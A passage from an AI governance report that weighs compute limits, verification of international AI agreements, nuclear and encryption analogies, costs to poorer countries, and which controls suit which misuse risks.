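| Research that advances AI towards superintelligence or weakens verification | Prohibited |

Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips through sales records, power use, whistleblowers and inspections. The limits would restrict training well, since sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But the same chips would pass 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, so even a permitted cluster could break the monitoring rule.

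Running models would be harder to restrict than training them. Sixteen H200s count as 16 H100-equivalents and have enough memory for Kimi K3. About 100 H20s also count as 16 H100-equivalents and have enough memory for several copies. A limit based on calculation speed therefore does not prevent people from using a dangerous model that is already public. Scher and colleagues intend to preserve access to current AI, so this is not a flaw by their standard, but it matters to anyone who wants the agreement to stop misuse.

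The ban on research is the most intrusive part of the plan, but the plan would not last without it. If methods became three times as efficient each year, then after a little over four years 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes 10^26 FLOP today. Barnett's study of earlier techniques suggests that limits on compute would not be enough to stop such improvements.

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead, expose sensitive information and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They think the danger of extinction outweighs these drawbacks, but admit that governments do not yet have the political will. They also estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months, which is consistent with the measured lags.

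*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) examines a milder agreement, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance but not have to limit them. Even this agreement faces an old arms control problem, because inspections that reassure one side also reveal the other side's secrets. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed, and that year's treaty did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

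Daley adds that better analysis can make the problem worse, because it lets inspectors infer more secrets from the same records. Cryptography may help, since a chip could prove that it obeyed a limit without revealing what it calculated. But verification can't give a country a reason to sign a deal. A leading country that expects its advantage to last has little interest in warning its rivals. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will reject any deal that keeps China permanently in second place, and that Washington may have to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal.

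### Comparisons with nuclear material and encryption

Supporters of control usually compare AI with nuclear weapons, and opponents compare it with encryption. Each comparison fits part of the technology.

| | Nuclear weapons | Encryption in the 1990s | Training a frontier model | Running a published model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is scarce | Highly enriched uranium and plutonium | Almost nothing, once people had fast personal computers | Hundreds of thousands of chips, experienced staff | A few dozen chips for the largest models, one for small ones |
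| What people can copy | Designs, but not the material | Everything | Methods, but not chips | The weights, perfectly |
| What outsiders can see | Fuel plants and most tests | Very little | Large data centres and their power use | Very little |

The nuclear record seems encouraging. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear capabilities by the 1970s, but only nine have nuclear weapons today. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk for a philanthropic adviser, explains in Asterisk magazine that the spread slowed mainly because most states decided against building a bomb. Allies offered them protection, exporters controlled key equipment, cheaters faced sanctions or air strikes, and a strong norm developed against acquiring nuclear weapons.

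Much of what has limited the spread of nuclear weapons would be hard to reproduce for AI. Norms and security guarantees influence governments, but not terrorists. Countries also want capable AI for hospitals, schools and businesses, while a nuclear bomb has no civilian use. Robichaud notes that IAEA inspectors know which nuclear activities are dangerous, whereas experts do not yet agree on which AI activities are.

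The cost of nuclear weapons also fell far more slowly than the cost of AI capabilities. Kennedy's defence secretary feared that nuclear weapons might become two to five times cheaper over about a decade. If the cost of an AI capability falls threefold each year, it falls by the same amount in 8 to 18 months.

Robichaud replies to pessimists that the nuclear regime also began weak. In its early years the NPT was "more signal than barrier", and governments strengthened it over three decades, after shocks such as India's nuclear test in 1974. Weak AI rules today therefore do not prove that strong ones are impossible. But a regime for a fixed AI capability would not have three decades, because the cost of achieving it falls a thousandfold in about six years.

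The failed encryption controls of the 1990s are a closer comparison for published weights. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, argues more generally that controls on software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical goods.

Slow hardware delayed the spread of encryption. Researchers published the RSA method in the late 1970s, but most people could not use it until personal computers became fast enough, more than a decade later. The need for AI chips may delay the spread of frontier AI for a similarly limited time.

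The failure of controls on encryption is strong evidence that governments cannot contain something anyone can copy and run. That failure did little harm, and probably a lot of good, because encryption mostly protects people. So it is not evidence that society can safely live with every AI capability once it has spread.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) also compares AI with biological and chemical weapons. Inspectors can visit declared chemical plants, but the treaty against biological weapons has no system for verifying compliance. Governments can therefore ban something they cannot inspect, though they have to rely on intelligence gathering and one another's restraint.

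### Costs to universities and poorer countries

The limits Scher and colleagues propose would end most of the larger training projects at public institutions. Switzerland's Apertus and the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 each took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, so a coalition member could not repeat either. Singapore's adapted SEA-LION model would need approval. An academic with four GPUs would keep the GPUs but could lose the right to study how to make training more efficient, one of the few areas where small groups have influenced the frontier.

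Poorer countries have more to lose than rich ones from limits on open weights. Most cannot train large models, and Gomes argues that adapting published ones is one of their few realistic ways to get AI they control. Without that option, they would have to send their data to foreign providers. Falling prices only partly solve this problem. Leicht, who writes on AI policy, points out that a country that must defend itself against the best models cannot wait for them to get cheaper.

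Restrictions also have drawbacks for the countries that impose them. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that US rules against open-weight models would let other countries take the lead in them.

Governments could offset some of these losses. Belfield's agency would have a duty to share benefits. Scher and colleagues suggest giving member states access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and Gomes discusses subsidised access to monitored cloud services. These offers would help only if recipients could rely on them. After the United States cut off even its allies from Fable in June 2026, a poorer country would have good reason to want a binding guarantee or its own copy of the weights.

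### What the choice depends on

R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily. The answer varies by type of harm, depending on how much compute the harm requires, how long defences take to put in place, and whether the attacker needs other scarce resources. The entries below are rough judgements.

| Harm | Compute needed | Time to build defences | Other scarce inputs | Most promising policy |
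|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing attacks on known software flaws | One copy of a model | Days for a browser maker, years for some hospitals | Few | Short early access for defenders, faster updates |
| Attacking thousands of networks at once | Large-scale | The same | Initial access to the networks | Customer checks by cloud companies, chip controls |
| Helping a novice make a dangerous pathogen | One copy | Years for vaccines and monitoring | DNA, materials, laboratory skill | Withhold weights, screen DNA orders |
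| A rival state's large-scale military or scientific use | Very large-scale | Uncertain | Chips, power, experienced staff | Chip controls, agreements on verification |

Chip controls are most useful against harms that need large-scale compute. An attacker who wants 10,000 agents working all day needs about 2,500 B300s, which are much harder to hide than the single server that can run one copy. If one copy is enough to cause the harm, control can only work before the weights are published. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) likewise argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

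The strongest reason to withhold a model's weights is that the model could help someone make biological weapons. One copy of the weights could be enough for an attack, the damage could be enormous, and vaccines take years. But an attacker who knows how to make a pathogen still needs materials, and suppliers can refuse suspicious orders for DNA even if the customer's model runs on a hidden computer. Sytsma, Toner, and Hendrycks and colleagues disagree about much else, but all of them see value in controls like this. Software attacks are harder to block this way because an attacker needs little more than a model and an internet connection, so protection depends mostly on defenders.

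Officials can check whether a proposed control would delay a capability's spread until a particular defence is ready. If the defence takes 18 months and the capability would otherwise spread in eight months, the control has to add ten months. If the cost of training falls threefold a year, the control must raise that cost by a factor of 2.5, and if it falls tenfold, by a factor of almost seven. The higher cost delays attackers only if they have to train the model themselves. If a developer publishes equally capable weights in the eighth month, attackers can use those while the defence is still ten months from completion.
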